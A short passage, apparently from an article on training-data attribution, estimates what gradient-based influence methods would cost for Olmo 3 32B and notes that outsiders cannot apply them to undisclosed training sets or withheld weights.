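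A developer could compute the gradients, but it would be expensive. For Olmo 3 32B, one pass over all the training data would cost on the order of $2.75 million, the estimated cost of the original training run. The BIF with 2,000 draws would cost about 670 times as much, or $1.8 billion.

Even if these methods need less computation, outsiders can't search an undisclosed training set, such as Llama 3's, for the texts that most influenced the model. If a developer also withholds the weights, only the developer can run the methods or check the results.
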